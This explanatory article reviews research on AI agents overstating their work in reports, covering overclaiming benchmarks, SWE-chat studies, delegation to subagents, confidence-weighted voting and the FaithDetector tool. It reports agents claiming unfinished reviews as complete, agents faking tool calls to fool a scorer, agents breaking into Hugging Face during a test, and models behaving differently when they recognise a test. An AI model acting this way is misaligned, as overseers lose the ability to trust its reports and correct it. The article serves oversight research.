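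Software determined which files each agent had opened, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the report disclosed that some were left unopened. It was given the agent's report and the list of unopened files, but not the trajectory. Smyth and colleagues collected eight judgements of each incomplete review, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the unopened files, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time.

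The rates apply to long, tedious reviews and may be much lower elsewhere. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building new agents or improving existing ones, and compared 61 of their final reports with the records. Nine reports (15%) claimed a completion that the records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so an overseer with little time should check claims of success first.

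### Reports in everyday coding

Yang and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary work. Their November 2026 study sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. Of those reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of the 162 contained two or more. The study counts a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond the evidence or if the record contradicts it, so the 37% includes more than overclaiming.

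The researchers classified 339 other claims by type of error, all of which agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Agents overstated the success of their work in 69% of these claims. They misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result, in 13%, gave a faulty technical explanation in 12%, and credited work or evidence to the wrong source or version in 8%. A claim could fall into more than one group. The proportions may differ for errors that users never notice.

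In one case, the agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the merged code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a new branch of the project's main copy, and the pull request took its code from a contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated.

The developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried uploading to the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It eventually realised it had used the wrong copy, uploaded the code to the contributor's copy, and confirmed that the pull request contained the code and had no conflicts.

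The tests were good evidence about the merged code, but they couldn't show that the agent had delivered it. An accurate report would have been, "I merged the code and it passed 225 tests, but I haven't checked the pull request." The developer could then have checked the pull request or told the agent to check it.

After a challenge like this one, users needed an average of 4.3 more turns (median three) to deal with the problem, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes on it (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work.

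### Reports that other agents read

A hedge can disappear when one agent summarises another's work. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent was investigating why an app played no sound. A second agent, to which it had delegated an assessment, suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the first agent stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio, although no test had isolated that component as the cause. A developer who believed the report could have stopped looking for the fault elsewhere.

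Agents may also pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, in which the company acknowledges this problem. They also ran an experiment on delegation with six Claude and GPT models, requiring agents to use subagents in 600 runs and to work alone in another 600.

| Measure | Working alone | Using subagents |
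|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegating work to subagents reduced the total number of misleading reports because more of the reviews were complete. But agents that delegated were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. They disclosed 12 of 195 gaps, while agents working alone disclosed 66 of 342.

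One possible reason is that the main agent sees only its subagents' reports, so it may not know which files they skipped. It would then be claiming a complete review without checking, rather than contradicting something it had seen. The two groups of incomplete reviews may also have differed in difficulty, since agents that delegated could have finished the easier reviews and left the harder ones incomplete.

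An agent can check delegated work before reporting it. In one run of the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 had a subagent read part of a collection, then verified the subagent's main findings itself, including the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm. In its report, Claude stated which parts it had read and which it had delegated.

Keeping a hedge in the message helps only if the next model responds to it sensibly, and early models did not. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) gave GPT-3 trivia questions along with the start of an answer that expressed certainty or doubt, such as "I'm certain it's", for the model to complete. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" reduced its accuracy to 14%, while many other openings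 gave perfect scores.

The researchers found that in a popular training dataset, expressions of doubt were more common in answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty were more common in questions. GPT-3 may therefore have been imitating those patterns instead of weighing the evidence. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which answered 82% of one set of questions correctly after hedges and 79% after confident phrases. The phrases also began the model's own answer instead of coming from another agent, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. Developers can run a similar test on the model that will receive the hedges.

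Some newer systems send confidence as a separate signal. Lin and colleagues describe DebUnc, a 2025 method that attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message, either in words or by adjusting the receiving model's attention to the message. In ReConcile, agents vote on an answer, with each vote weighted by that agent's confidence.

ReConcile rescales the agents' confidence scores before the vote, because models use the scale differently. Suppose one agent is 99% confident that a ticket is refundable and another is 70% confident that it isn't. If the first agent is right 60% of the time when it reports 99%, and the second is right 80% of the time when it reports 70%, the second agent wins the vote after rescaling.

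Lin and colleagues argue that sharing confidence also has a risk, because a confident message from one agent could make another abandon a right answer. They cite evidence that models trained on human preferences may do this when a user disagrees.

### When agreement is weak evidence

If several agents reach the same answer independently, their agreement is evidence that it is right. Let Y be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let v_j be the vote of agent j. For m independent agents, Lin and colleagues write

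$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid v_1,\ldots,v_m)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid v_1,\ldots,v_m)}=\ln\frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{\Pr(Y=0)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\Pr(v_j\mid Y=1)}{\Pr(v_j\mid Y=0)}$$

"Independent" means that once we know whether the claim is true, one agent's vote tells us nothing more about another's.

Suppose a ticket is equally likely to be refundable or not, and three agents, each right 70% of the time, all say it is. If they reached their answers independently, each answer multiplies the odds that the ticket is refundable by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Together, the three answers raise the odds to 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. But if two of the agents copied the first, their answers add no evidence, and the probability is 70%. A traveller who sees only that all three agents agreed can't tell which figure applies.

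Lin and colleagues describe one method meant to detect such false consensus. It reconstructs which agents read which messages, then tests whether each agent would have voted differently without those messages. It gives less weight to votes that would have changed, which yields an estimate of how many independent votes the group cast.

Agents that run on the same model can make the same errors even if they never communicate, because of the self-consistent errors described earlier. In a small test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models made 17 errors on trivia questions. For six of those errors, all three extra samples supported the mistake.

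Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but they may not. When the three coding models described earlier made the same forecast about a patch, they were usually wrong. Lin and colleagues also report a medical study in which the errors of specialist agents were more independent than those of copies of one generalist.

The same arithmetic can tell a group when to stop deliberating. In a method based on Abraham Wald's sequential test, the group adds up the evidence for and against an answer and continues while the total Λ satisfies

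$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}<\Lambda<\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

where α and β are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection that it will tolerate. If both are 5%, the limits are about −2.94 and 2.94. An independent vote from an agent that is right 70% of the time moves the total by 0.85, so the group would stop once one side led by four votes. Agents that have read each other's messages break the assumption of independence, and could reach the limit by repeating one error four times.

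### Checking a report against the log

The most direct remedy for overclaiming is to compare the agent's report with the log of what it did. Yang and colleagues propose that, whenever an agent claims success, it should state which version of the work it means, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim, and what it hasn't checked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode using a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin froze when the user tried it. Their version of the report gives the test result and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." They haven't yet tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions.

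The software around the model could write part of the report itself. In the proof review, an automatic line reading "Opened 1 of 240 files" would have exposed Claude Sonnet 5's false claim immediately. This takes little extra work, because the log already contains the tool calls.

A log of the files an agent opened can't show whether it checked them properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs, it also reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

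The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected the scorer to inspect their records.

Comparing each claim with the log is slow for a person, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do it automatically. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into claims, compares each one with the trajectory, and gives a judgement with the evidence for it. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of error they had found in the admitted cases. FaithDetector judges whether the report describes the work accurately, whereas the bug-finding reviewers described earlier judge the work itself.

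The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 289 (60%) | 78 |
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 |

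FaithDetector missed less than half as many unfaithful claims as the simple request did, and it raised fewer false alarms. Its average F1 score over faithful and unfaithful claims was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the simple request. It raised 463 alarms in 409 reports, so a reviewer would have about one claim per report to check, and about nine in ten alarms would be justified.

These results may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's advantage. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. The simple request was only one sentence long, and a more careful prompt might have closed part of the gap. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, but the human annotators accepted the inference.

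Developers could use such a detector in training, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to evade an imperfect one. Penalising only false claims would also encourage agents to leave things out. The researchers suggest testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one hedged too heavily. An evaluator should give all three the same score for the task but different scores for the reporting.

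### Asking the agent to admit its failures

An overseer can also ask an agent for a separate report on where its work fell short. OpenAI calls its version a "confession". An agent may lose points for admitting a gap if one score covers both the work and the account of it. With a separate score for honesty, it can get credit for an accurate admission even when the work is poor.

Training an agent to admit that it can't do an impossible task may not be enough to make it admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may still have helped, but there was no version of the models without it for comparison.

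The wording of the question probably matters too. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. The models' direct answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and the models understated how often they would do something harmful. "Do you exaggerate your work?" is therefore unlikely to get a useful answer. "Which files did you not open?" is a better question because the agent can consult its record and the overseer can check the answer.

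Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Suppose an agent fails seriously in 5% of its runs and confesses to 90% of those failures. The share of its confessions that are true then depends on how often it confesses falsely. If it does so in 20% of the other runs, only 19% of its confessions are true. If it does so in 2.5% of them, about 65% are true. A company should therefore measure false confessions on runs it knows were clean before it sends reviewers to investigate every confession.

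### Developers' own audits

Some developers now test their own models for false reports. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which summarizes one of these cards, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't carry over to every task. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 reviews. The two tests measure different things, so a company should look for results on work like its own and treat a low rate on short coding summaries as weak evidence about long reviews.

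Audits of real use can find problems that a test wouldn't cover. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring kinds of failure that Anthropic found in 886 sessions in which its own staff used Claude Mythos 5. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Skipping checks leaves an agent with too little evidence, and presenting guesses as facts hides that from the reader.

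Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, and the GPT-5.6 system card also lists "overclaiming success" among the problems in such tasks.

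A model that recognises a test may report more carefully during it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

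Companies that use agents can partly avoid this problem by comparing a random sample of real reports with the logs after the work is finished, when the agent can no longer react to the check. If 5% of reports contain a false claim of completion, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
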